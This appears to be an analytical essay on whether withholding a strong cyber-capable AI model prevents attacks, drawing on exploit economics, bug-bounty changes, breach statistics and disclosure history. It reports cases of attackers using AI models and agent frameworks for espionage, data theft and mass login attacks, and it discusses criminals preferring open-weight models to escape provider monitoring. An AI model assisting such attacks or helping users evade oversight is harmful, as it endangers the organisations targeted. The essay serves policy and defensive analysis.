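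Smart contracts allow a more direct comparison, because an exploit can move money straight to the attacker. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project supported by Anthropic, first gave ten models 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. With up to eight attempts per contract, the models together exploited 207 of them in simulation.

In simulation, the models stole as much as $4.6 million from contracts that real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. Two contracts accounted for 92% of this. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between how complicated an exploit was and how much it earned. Earnings depended on how much money the contract held. An exploit can therefore be extremely valuable without being difficult, so its price is a poor measure of the skill behind it.

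In October 2025, the researchers looked for new flaws in 2,849 recent contracts, each with at least $1,000 available for trading. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. It found two exploitable flaws:

| | Average per exploit |
|---|---|
| Cost of the search | $1,738 |
| Money obtained | $1,847 |
| Profit | $109 |

GPT-5 was publicly available, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the same two flaws. So models from well before Mythos Preview could already find and exploit zero-days at a small profit, as the critics would expect. But the whole search made only $218, which wouldn't have paid for an hour or two of a specialist's time. One exploit earned about $2,500 and the other about $1,200, so the search would have lost money if GPT-5 had missed either flaw.

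Cheaper models most affect attacks this close to breaking even. The number of tokens Claude models needed for a successful exploit fell by 70% over four generations. If the cost of the whole search fell by as much, the profit would rise from $218 to about $2,650, and contracts holding much less money would become worth attacking. The cost may not fall that far, because the 70% figure covers only successful attempts, and nearly all of the $3,476 went on contracts where GPT-5 found nothing.

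Attackers may also pay less than the list price for a model. Google's researchers found criminals selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). At that discount, the search would cost about $100. This access is unreliable because AI companies close the accounts they catch, although some sellers promise replacements. Withholding a model from general release also leaves fewer accounts for criminals to steal.

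However, a cheap exploit is worth less if other people can find it just as cheaply. Four days after the models found one of the two flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. Someone else independently rescued the money that the other flaw had exposed.

The study also found a difference in skill that doesn't show up in a count of successes. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both exploited the same contract, but GPT-5 took $1.1 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 also attacked related contracts with the same weakness. But repeated attempts had helped the best models of a year earlier more than the newest ones, so some of the progress was in doing on the first attempt what older models could do in several.

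### What changed in 2026

In spring 2026, Google raised its reward for the hardest attack on a Pixel's security chip by half and cut its standard rewards for flaws in Chrome. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, the base reward for a memory error fell to $500, and researchers said some rewards were a tenth of their previous size. Google still offered up to $250,000 for a complete attack on Chrome. On Android, Google said it was prioritizing the kinds of flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding.

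The cuts fit the view that effort had limited the discovery of ordinary flaws, and that AI reduced the effort needed. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) dates from 5 May, when the public still had no access to a model like Mythos Preview. SecurityWeek reported that widely available tools were already producing a surge of reports. Earlier models were therefore good enough to change this part of the market, which supports the critics.

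But a lower bounty doesn't prove that good reports had become easier to produce. Google's own tools had also improved, so it had less need to pay outsiders for simple flaws or long explanations. And many of the new reports were wrong, so software makers had to spend more on checking reports to find each real flaw.

Some programmes couldn't keep up:

- **Spring:** The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in open-source software, stopped taking new reports.
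- **July:** GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, split its programme into a public and a private one, as Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, reported.
- **October:** Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme. Many of the automated reports were invalid, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

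The published offers for complete phone attacks didn't fall. There are several possible reasons, and they have different implications for withholding:

| Possible reason | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| AI models can't yet build these attacks reliably | Skill is still scarce, and withholding a model that has it could matter a great deal |
| Phones are becoming harder to attack | AI may have made the work cheaper, but better defences have cancelled this out |
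| Buyers pay for the value of access, not for the seller's work | Prices could stay high even if sellers' costs had collapsed |
| Exploits wear out faster, so buyers need more of them | Extra demand could hide a fall in costs |
| The lists are out of date or mainly advertising | The offers say little about the market in 2026 |

Brokers' price lists can't show how recent models have affected exploit prices, since Crowdfense's dates from 2024. Apple raised its bounty in October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it wasn't responding to that model. Apple wanted to attract research into the long chains of exploits that spyware companies use, and a company like Apple can raise its bounty to compete with brokers even when the supply of exploits is growing.

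Exploits appear to be losing their value faster. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) argues that a zero-day in software that AI models examine constantly should count as a "half-day", because someone else may find it at any time. d'Antoine works at Margin Research, a security firm with an interest in how people value such exploits. On this account, buyers can no longer assume that an exploit will stay exclusive or last for years, and the supply could swing quickly between too many exploits and too few.

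Google's price changes are better evidence than the brokers' lists, because one buyer revised several prices at the same time. Google paid less for the flaws that public models were finding in large numbers, and as much or more for complete attacks. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Google said it had been making complete attacks harder, so part of the difference may come from better defences. Either way, a model that can find a $500 flaw isn't enough for an attacker to build a $250,000 exploit.

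## What limits attackers in practice?

Few attackers need a $250,000 exploit. Many get in with a stolen password or a flaw that the software's maker fixed months ago, and then run short of something else, such as skilled staff or victims who will pay. If a lack of exploits isn't limiting a group, withholding a model that builds them well won't prevent many of its attacks.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

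Many internet users neglect basic security, yet most get through a year unharmed. Florêncio and Herley explained why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). An attack on a million people must be profitable on average, not just against some of them. For example, knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than they are worth.

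Suppose it costs $1 to find out the name of one person's dog, and one name in 10,000 opens an account with $2,000 in it. Trying a million people would cost $1 million and bring in $200,000, so nobody does it, even though it would work on 100 of them. If AI cut the cost to 30 cents a name, the attack would still lose $100,000. At 10 cents it would make $100,000, and all million people would become targets. So costs can fall for years without changing the number of attacks, which can then jump sharply once the attacks become profitable.

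Choosing targets better can also make an attack profitable. If a model could pick out 10,000 people who together held half of those 100 accounts, the attacker would spend $10,000 at the old price and take $100,000.

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley distinguishes attacks that take about the same effort however many people they hit, such as a mass email, from attacks that take work on each victim. Attackers who work on each victim reach far fewer people, so they need rich victims they can recognise in advance. Language models much weaker than Mythos Preview can now do much of this work, such as reading someone's posts and writing a convincing message, so withholding Mythos Preview would hardly affect such attacks.

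### Attackers reuse old exploits

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, treated a new exploit as an investment. The attacker pays once to develop it, then earns money from the machines it opens until their owners install the fix. If an exploit works on a share θ of N machines, and owners patch at a rate λ, the number still open after time t is:

N·θ·e^(−λt)

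If a million machines start out vulnerable and the patching rate is 0.1 a month, about 300,000 are still vulnerable after a year, so attackers can keep making money from the old exploit. A second exploit for the same version of the program would reach mostly the same machines and bring in little extra money. Allodi and colleagues therefore predicted that attackers who target many machines at once would use one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to add new exploits.

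They checked this against about two million attack records from the security company Symantec, covering more than a million machines for up to three years. Attackers mostly repeated the same exploit. When two attacks on a machine were 1,000 days apart, they still used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. The evidence was mixed for servers, and the model explained only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines an attack hit. The data end in 2013 and leave out specialised groups that pick a few valuable targets.

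If this still holds, making exploits easier to produce would add fewer attacks than one might expect, because a second way into the same machine is of little use to an attacker. In the one exception in the data, attackers used two exploits against Internet Explorer 7. The second was little more than a copy of the first and took almost no work to make. Because this type of attack was unreliable, the second may also have compromised machines that the first missed. AI could make many more exploits that easy to produce.

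Attackers of this kind also rarely build their own exploits. They buy or rent them from a shared pool, so one skilled builder with a strong model could supply many people who don't have access to that model.

### How break-ins start

Allodi and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers used only about 100 of 50,000 published vulnerabilities, or 0.2%. The share still seems tiny. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, confirmed attacks on 146 newly published severe vulnerabilities in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. According to Le Fil IA's *Octobre noir* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote for a French news site, about 4,000 vulnerabilities were being published each month before April 2026. At that rate, the 146 attacked vulnerabilities are about 0.3% of a year's total. The true share is higher, because Rapid7's count leaves out milder flaws and attacks that nobody noticed.

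Zero-days are rarer still. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google (2026) counted 90 that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Their count covers only attacks that someone detected and made public.

Attackers usually don't need zero-days because organisations are slow to install fixes. Rapid7 found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to five in a year. The median time to patch such a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, according to Verizon's annual study of breaches, as reported in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). These figures cover different sets of flaws, but they suggest that attackers often have more than a month to exploit a flaw before it is fully patched.

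If better models cut the five days to zero, a typical organisation would be exposed for only about an eighth longer. The change would affect an organisation that installs every fix within four days much more, because until now it has usually been safe before the attacks began.

Exploits have nonetheless become a more common way for attackers to break in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* says 31% of breaches began with a software vulnerability, up from 20% the year before according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. The data run from November 2024 to October 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. Verizon blamed slow patching, and thought organisations were falling behind because they had so many more flaws to fix. AI that finds flaws faster could put them further behind even if attackers never use it.

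Stolen passwords were the first step in 13% of the breaches Verizon studied and played some part in 39%, according to the password company Passwork. Rapid7 reports that 43.9% of the incidents it investigated began with a working account that had no second login check. The samples differ, but in both, most break-ins began with something other than an exploit.

### What each group is short of

Governments and the spyware companies that sell to them come closest to being short of exploits. Google identified who was behind 42 of the 90 zero-days, and The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* reports that 18 of these were definitely or probably the work of spyware companies. Chinese espionage groups used at least ten. Some attacks on phones needed three or more flaws, and phone makers keep fixing flaws, so these attackers always need new ones.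 They have little reason to fear arrest in the countries they work for. A model as good as Mythos Preview could ease their main shortage, but they are also the attackers most able to hire experts instead.

Charrier and colleagues attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025. Microsoft describes another way North Korea makes money, in which North Koreans take remote IT jobs under false identities. This involves no exploit but requires a great deal of routine work over months, and AI makes it easier to invent and maintain the identities.

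Ransomware crews, who lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment, can buy access to its network. Google linked only nine of the 90 zero-days to groups that were after money, and only two of those led to ransomware. Once inside, the crews have to reach and take control of the important machines, then bargain with the victim. AI agents could do more of this work, but they can't make victims pay, and 69% of the victims in Verizon's data didn't. At that rate, a crew needs about three victims for each payment. It must then launder the money and avoid arrest, which better exploits don't help with.

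A zero-day is worth having when it affects widely used software, because one exploit can then compromise many victims at once. In one campaign, extortionists who claimed to belong to the Cl0p gang used flaws in Oracle's business software weeks before a fix existed, then sent threats to executives at many organisations.

People who sell ransomware crews access to organisations' networks need a steady supply of working logins. Among ransomware victims whose passwords had leaked before the attack, half had the leak in the preceding 95 days. Collecting and testing logins is mostly labour, which AI agents can do. But access sellers would also gain from a good exploit builder, since an exploit for a newly patched flaw in a common network device could get them into hundreds of networks before the owners install the patch.

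Much of the work in all these criminal businesses is dull. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found in 2020 that running a cybercrime service often means keeping servers running and answering customers' complaints, and that boredom leads people to quit.

Novices lack skill at several steps and may also lack patience. Loeb (2016) describes a survey in which the average attacker earned $28,744 a year for about 705 hours of work, or $41 an hour. About 60% said they would give up on a target that took 40 more hours. At that wage, 40 hours are worth about $1,600, so even a modest extra cost might deter many attackers. The survey is old and self-reported, but it fits the view that much of computer security works by making attacks tedious.

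### How attackers have used AI

AI was helping attackers well before Mythos Preview. Understanding AI mentions two cases that became public in February 2026. In Mexico, someone used Claude to help steal millions of government records on taxpayers and voters, and Russian hackers used AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls.

The largest set of cases comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), in which Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop tools for attacks, mostly malware. Only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the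 sample includes only people Anthropic caught and had enough information about.

Verizon, which used some of the same data, concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", as CGTN (2026) reported. Verizon warned that this conclusion might soon be out of date.

In September 2025, a Chinese state-linked group used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, though only a few of the break-ins succeeded, according to SOCRadar's *Rise of the AI-Driven Espionage Engine*. Anthropic says Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. If the attackers' time was the limit, the same team could have run five to ten times as many operations. Guru and colleagues found that the group used an unremarkable number of hacking techniques. It stood out for connecting Claude to ordinary open-source tools in a scaffold that could carry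 out one step after another. As the critics would expect, an older model with a good scaffold had eased a shortage of labour.

A year later, other groups no longer needed to build such a scaffold themselves. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, used the free, open-source framework ARTEX. Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026) reports that in mid-October the group spent four days guessing passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. The campaign failed after more than 151,000 attempts, about 460 per account.

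The next day it attacked through ConnectWise, whose backup service had wide access to its customers' Microsoft accounts. Its agents tried to sign in at more than 2,250 organisations, at up to 2,900 attempts a minute. In some cases they gained privileged access in under three hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. Microsoft did not say how many organisations the group broke into.

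Storm-0940 got into many organisations through a trusted supplier, but making more attempts did not get it past the passwords. The AI agents added speed and labour. Burke (2026) reports in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* that, according to Microsoft, they can work nights and holidays and try several routes at once. ARTEX works with any AI model, so the campaign doesn't show that attackers needed one as strong as Mythos Preview.

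Other users of ARTEX seem to want the same kind of help. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes agents that searched the code-sharing site GitHub for keys that developers had left exposed. By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that were using the framework to speed up work they already did, such as scanning networks and attacking logins and websites. One of them, Storm-3358, wanted money and had started targeting financial companies in October. Microsoft sells defences against such attacks, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them.

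Attackers have also used AI to build exploits. In May 2026, Google said it had caught a group with a zero-day exploit that AI had developed, the first known case, and might have prevented a large attack (reported in Backlist's *Google reports first AI-developed zero-day exploit seen in the wild*, 2026). The public had no access to a model of Mythos Preview's class until June, so the group probably used an earlier model.

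### Does privacy matter more than skill?

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (June 2026), Saxe argued that criminals had more to gain from a model they could use privately than from the model best at building exploits. Anyone who used Claude or ChatGPT for an attack left a record of their methods and targets with the company, which Saxe thought had deterred many attackers. GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model that many people considered good enough for long tasks, and attackers could run it without being monitored. Saxe also argued that no single task limits most cybercrime, so a model that helps with many tasks would change more than one that excels at exploits.

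The evidence supports the last point. Most break-ins don't begin with an exploit, and the banned Claude accounts typically used the model for 16 different techniques.

The claim that monitoring kept attackers away has less support. Hundreds of them used Claude anyway, including a state espionage group that had strong reason to want secrecy. But Anthropic found those attackers, studied their methods and closed their accounts, which is the risk Saxe described. Anthropic can't tell from its records how many others stayed away because of that risk.

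The timing is roughly what Saxe predicted. A Microsoft executive spoke of a wave of AI-driven attacks from early October, about four months after GLM-5.2 came out. But by then attackers also had the stronger GLM-5.3 and ready-made frameworks such as ARTEX, so we can't conclude from the wave that privacy was the main attraction.

Running a model privately also costs money. Saxe estimated that GLM-5.2 needed eight NVIDIA H200 chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, running the model day and night costs about $17,500 a month. A successful ransomware crew could easily afford that, but most novices could not. Saxe expected criminals to sell access to private models, which would bring down the price. Buyers would then have to trust a criminal with the information they had wanted to hide from Anthropic.

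Saxe's view therefore fits ransomware crews best and spyware companies worst, because spyware companies already work in private and need exploits for well-defended phones, while GLM-5.2 seldom got beyond triggering a flaw on ExploitBench. If Saxe is right about monitoring, general access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's servers would have attracted fewer criminals than its abilities suggest, so withholding it prevented less harm.

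### How many attacks would cheaper exploits add?

A group can complete only as many attacks as its scarcest step allows. The following invented numbers show how many victims a ransomware crew could handle at each step in a month:

| | Getting in | Work inside networks | Bargaining and laundering | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Exploits become much cheaper | 80 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
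| Agents double the staff's output | 40 | 20 | 15 | 15 |

Cheaper exploits don't let the crew carry out more attacks, because it already has more ways into victims' networks than it can use. Agents let it carry out five more attacks a month, at which point bargaining with victims and laundering money become the limit. A crew like the one that attacked Oracle's customers is an exception, because it could steal data from many victims with one exploit and little further work.

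Access sellers would probably respond most to cheaper exploits. If one exploit opens 200 organisations before they patch, a seller who goes from one exploit a month to five could offer access to 1,000 organisations a month instead of 200. But short-staffed crews won't buy five times as much access, so much of the effect would be a lower price. Attacks would rise steeply only if AI agents also took over the work inside networks.

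Cheaper exploits would lead governments and spyware companies to carry out few additional attacks compared with the volume of ordinary crime, but those attacks would be serious. Doubling the number of zero-days that spyware companies used in 2025 would have added about 18, each of which could have worked against many phones. Lower prices might also allow governments that can't afford such tools today to start using them.

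Novices could add the largest number of attacks, mostly small ones. If 40 more hours of work would make 60 of every 100 attackers give up, removing 40 hours might bring a similar share back, turning every 40 attackers into 100. But most of the hours novices need to save go to routine work, much of which public models can already do.

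## What does the history of vulnerability disclosure show about keeping knowledge back?

Long before anyone withheld a model, security researchers argued about what to keep from attackers, usually about whether to publish a single vulnerability. Much of the argument about Mythos Preview repeats that earlier dispute, and researchers have measured the effects of some of the policies that came out of it.

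### From private reports to deadlines

In the early 1990s, someone who found a vulnerability usually told only the software's maker or CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Makers often did nothing for months, because a fix cost money and no customer knew about the flaw. In 1993, Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted full details of flaws, sometimes with a working exploit and before any patch existed. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, thought embarrassment would force makers to fix the flaws, while opponents pointed out that attackers also read the list.

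The dispute reached the newspapers in 1995, when Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that administrators and intruders alike could use to scan networks for known weaknesses. Critics compared the release to handing out weapons, and Farmer lost a job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics over it. The predicted wave of break-ins did not follow, but free access to SATAN did not make defenders fix everything. When Farmer scanned about 1,700 prominent websites at the end of 1996, well over half had serious weaknesses.

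Most researchers eventually settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately but sets a date for publication. In 2000, CERT/CC began publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker had a patch. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, has given makers 90 days since 2014. It has changed the details several times:

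- **2015:** It allowed 14 more days if a patch was about to come out.
- **2020:** It began waiting the full 90 days even when the maker patched sooner, so that users had time to install the fix.
- **2021:** It gave users 30 days after a patch before it published technical details.
- **2025:** It began announcing within a week which product had a flaw, without saying what the flaw was, so that companies building on that product could prepare.

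Project Zero reported in 2022 that software makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported to them in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Most of these makers were large companies, so the figures are weak evidence of how quickly volunteers fix flaws in the free software they maintain.

### What publication does to patches and attacks

Full disclosure seems to have pushed software makers to fix flaws faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) compared how quickly makers fixed flaws before and after the public knew about them. Disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

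Disclosure also helps attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used records of attacks on decoy computers. When a software maker patched a previously unknown flaw, attacks on it jumped and then slowly declined. When the flaw was already public, a patch reduced attacks. Patching an unknown flaw therefore revealed it to attackers, even though they had to study patches by hand at the time. In 2026, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's published fixes into exploits for about $1,000 each.

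*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared full disclosure of vulnerabilities with more limited disclosure. After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. The total number of attacks was about the same because they also died down sooner. Any delay gained by withholding a model is likewise useful only if defenders act during it.

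*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, models mathematically how a disclosure deadline influences software makers. In the model, a maker with no deadline patches later than would be best for everyone, because its customers bear much of the harm. A shorter deadline corrects this, but one that is too short reveals too many flaws to attackers before patches are ready.

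### Is it better to say nothing?

All these policies assume that someone should eventually disclose the flaw. In the mid-2000s, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned even that. A researcher who finds a flaw and keeps quiet does harm only if an attacker later finds the same one. Disclosing it therefore reduces the expected harm only if:

p × (S + P) > P

Here p is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, S is the harm attackers do while only they know about it, and P is the harm they do after it becomes public, to people who haven't patched yet.

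Suppose S is $1 million and P is $10 million. Disclosure then makes sense only if p is above 91%. If people patched so quickly that P fell to $100,000, disclosure would make sense whenever p was above about 9%. Faster patching therefore makes the case for disclosure much stronger.

Rescorla also checked whether discoveries in a given program became rarer as it aged, which would suggest that researchers were using up the supply of flaws. The records, which ran to 2003, were also consistent with a constant rate of discovery. Even on assumptions that favoured disclosure, it took roughly three years to find half of a program's flaws. If the supply is practically endless, p is close to zero and publishing a flaw mostly helps attackers.

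There are good reasons to doubt this conclusion. Rescorla lacked data on the pressure that disclosure puts on makers and left it out, but Arora and colleagues later found that it was considerable. Rescorla also relied on an estimate that secret flaws leak about a month after attackers find them. Later research on 18 zero-days found that secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, which makes S larger than Rescorla supposed. But the same research found that attacks increased by up to 100,000 times after disclosure, so P was often very large too. The secret attacks probably hit fewer but more valuable targets.

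### Stockpiles and EternalBlue

Governments act as though rediscovery is rare. The US National Security Agency (NSA) keeps some zero-days for spying, and officials from several agencies decide which ones to report to vendors. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) explains that the decision depends partly on how likely someone else is to find the flaw and use it against Americans. According to Lawfare, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose if rediscovery is unlikely enough and flaws last long enough.

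But an exploit kept secret can also be stolen. EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and the agency reportedly used it for more than five years. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017, probably after a warning from the NSA, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. In May, attackers used it in the WannaCry ransomware, which locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. In June, others used it in NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate.

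Microsoft's patch was two months old when WannaCry struck, so the attack exploited an N-day. An earlier warning from the NSA would have given people years to patch instead of weeks. But a patch in 2012 would also have shown attackers where to look. In 2017, attackers got a finished, reliable exploit, which is closer than a description of a flaw to what Anthropic worried about in April 2026.

EternalBlue was stolen, and rediscovery rates don't count theft. Using an exploit can also reveal it to others. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese espionage group had used versions of NSA tools a year before the Shadow Brokers published them, possibly after observing an NSA attack. Herr and colleagues note that attackers had already rediscovered and used one of the five serious flaws in the leak, though five flaws from an unknown stockpile are far too few to give a reliable rate.

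### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery. Ablon and Bogart, at RAND, checked how many zero-days in the private collection described earlier became publicly known. Herr and colleagues examined 2,679 reports of serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic. They counted a rediscovery when a second person or team independently reported the same flaw, which happened for 340 of the reports, or 12.7%.

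| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | Just over 200 | 2,679 |
| Who found them | One skilled group that kept them secret | Anyone who reported a flaw to the maker |
| What counts as rediscovery | The flaw becomes publicly known | Someone else reports it too |
| Rediscovered within three months | 0.9% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
| Rediscovered within a year | 5.8% | 10.8% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |

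The studies differ mainly because they looked at different flaws. A group that builds exploits for governments may search where others don't, often by hand. Many bug bounty hunters search the same few programs with similar automated tools, and flaws that are easy to find get reported twice. Bugcrowd's data, which Herr and colleagues cite, fit this explanation. People on its platform rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one level below.

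The type of software may also matter. Around 60% of the flaws RAND studied were in closed-source programs, mostly Microsoft's, while Herr and colleagues studied open-source code. RAND also had usable dates for only about 127 of its flaws.

Both methods probably miss a lot. Once a maker publishes a patch, nobody has much reason to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until then. Records are also incomplete. In 2014, two teams found Heartbleed, a years-old flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one. Herr and colleagues also overcounted in their first version, which included some duplicates that Google's own testing software had produced. They corrected these by hand.

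More importantly, neither study could detect cases where an attacker found a flaw and kept it secret, which is the kind of rediscovery that causes the harm in Rescorla's formula.

The gap between the studies may also be narrower than the yearly figures suggest. RAND's 5.8% is the median of yearly rates that varied widely. The lifetimes of the flaws RAND studied are consistent with about 13% becoming public each year, almost the same as the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found, although some of RAND's flaws may have become public for reasons other than rediscovery.

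### How AI search could shorten secrets

Suppose that before AI, about 13% of secret flaws were rediscovered each year. A flaw would then stay secret for about seven years on average. If AI made rediscovery ten times as frequent, that would fall to about eight months, and roughly three-quarters of secret flaws would be rediscovered within a year. The factor of ten is invented, but there are two reasons to expect an increase.

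One is that people find more flaws. Rescorla points out that if searchers find flaws in random order, the chance of rediscovering a given flaw can't be higher than the share of all flaws that people find. Two teams that each find 5% of a program's flaws will have about 5% of their finds in common. If better models let each team find 60%, the overlap rises to 60%.

The other is that searchers use the same tools. Herr and colleagues argued that when programs that look for crashes by feeding software random data are widely available, attackers probably use them too. Two people who give the same model the same code are even more likely to get the same answer. Different models can also find the same flaws, as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the two new smart-contract flaws.

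The overlap is far from complete, though, since AISLE found FreeBSD vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not reported.

The critics' argument about finding flaws implies that others often rediscover the same flaws. If so, many of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found by April would not have stayed secret for long, even with the model withheld, and withholding it would have protected people less than fast patching did. If earlier models rarely rediscovered them, the thousands of unpatched flaws were fairly likely to stay secret while the model was restricted. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer quoted in The Decoder, said the reports his project received from AI users had been obviously wrong, then became serious within about a month in early 2026. This is some evidence for the critics, since it shows that people without Mythos Preview were already searching the same code with some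 success.

### A model has no patch

Withholding Mythos Preview is like withholding a flaw in that people might find the same flaws anyway. But a flaw no longer needs to be kept secret once the software's maker has patched it and people have installed the patch. There is no equivalent patch for a model that can find flaws in software generally.

SATAN is a closer parallel, because it was also a general tool that helped both attackers and defenders. But it checked for weaknesses that experts already knew how to fix, so an administrator who ran it could remove most of the weaknesses an intruder could find with it. Mythos Preview finds flaws nobody has described, in software its user may be unable to change, and it can also build the exploit. The mild outcome in 1995 is therefore weak evidence that a general release in April 2026 would have been harmless.

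The nearest thing to a patch for a model is a thorough search using that model. If defenders run it on a program until it finds nothing more, and everyone installs the fixes, releasing the model adds little risk for that program. Curl may already have been close to this point, since Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw there. Most software would take much longer to reach it. Programmers keep adding new code, and each new model finds flaws the previous one missed. Devices whose owners never update them would also remain at risk.

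Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publication helps attackers more than defenders in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They warned AI researchers not to copy the openness of computer security without checking that the same conditions held. Disclosure works well for software flaws largely because makers can usually fix them and send the fix to everyone. In their account, the balance depends on several things, which for Mythos Preview point in different directions:

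- **Would people get the knowledge anyway?** Earlier models could already find many flaws, but were much worse at building exploits, so a general release would have added more on the exploit side.
- **Who can put it to use?** Attackers can usually act first, because patching takes more steps.
- **Is there a good fix?** For single flaws there usually is, which makes this case better for defenders than, say, a model that writes persuasive lies.
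- **Does the fix reach everyone?** Often it takes weeks, and some machines never get it.

Project Glasswing is more like coordinated disclosure than a government stockpile, because defenders could use the model while others waited. In Rescorla's account, a researcher who keeps a flaw secret gains only a delay, since nobody else knows to patch it. But Anthropic's partners could use the delay to reduce the harm that would follow release.

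But Anthropic did not copy the deadline, the part of coordinated disclosure that seems to have made it work. According to The Decoder, general release under the April plan depended on safeguards that Anthropic would first test on a less dangerous model. A fixed release date might have pushed partners to patch faster, but it would have helped maintainers outside the programme less. Unlike a software maker given a 90-day deadline for a specific flaw, those maintainers could only have known that a model better at finding flaws was coming.

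A stolen model would also be worse than a stolen exploit. After the EternalBlue leak, Windows users could protect themselves by installing one patch. If someone stole Mythos Preview's parameters, Anthropic could not recall them or tell the public which flaws to fix first.

### GPT-2 and the nine-month delay

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released a small version at the time, larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

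In August, before the staged release ended, two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The Decoder quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who thought the staged release wasn't particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also cited a survey in which readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version. By that measure, the last three months of withholding kept back almost no additional capability. The full model did no obvious harm after its release, so withholding it for nine months can't have prevented much harm.

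The GPT-2 case shows that a developer can overestimate a danger, and that a model which others can copy cheaply won't stay exclusive. It is weaker evidence about the value of withholding a dangerous model, because OpenAI feared uses that nobody had demonstrated, whereas Anthropic had working exploits. Defenders also had little to do in 2019, because a software patch can't stop readers from believing fake news.

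### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on, while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses are in the mathematics behind these methods, so they have been there from the start. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, and they are keeping back their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

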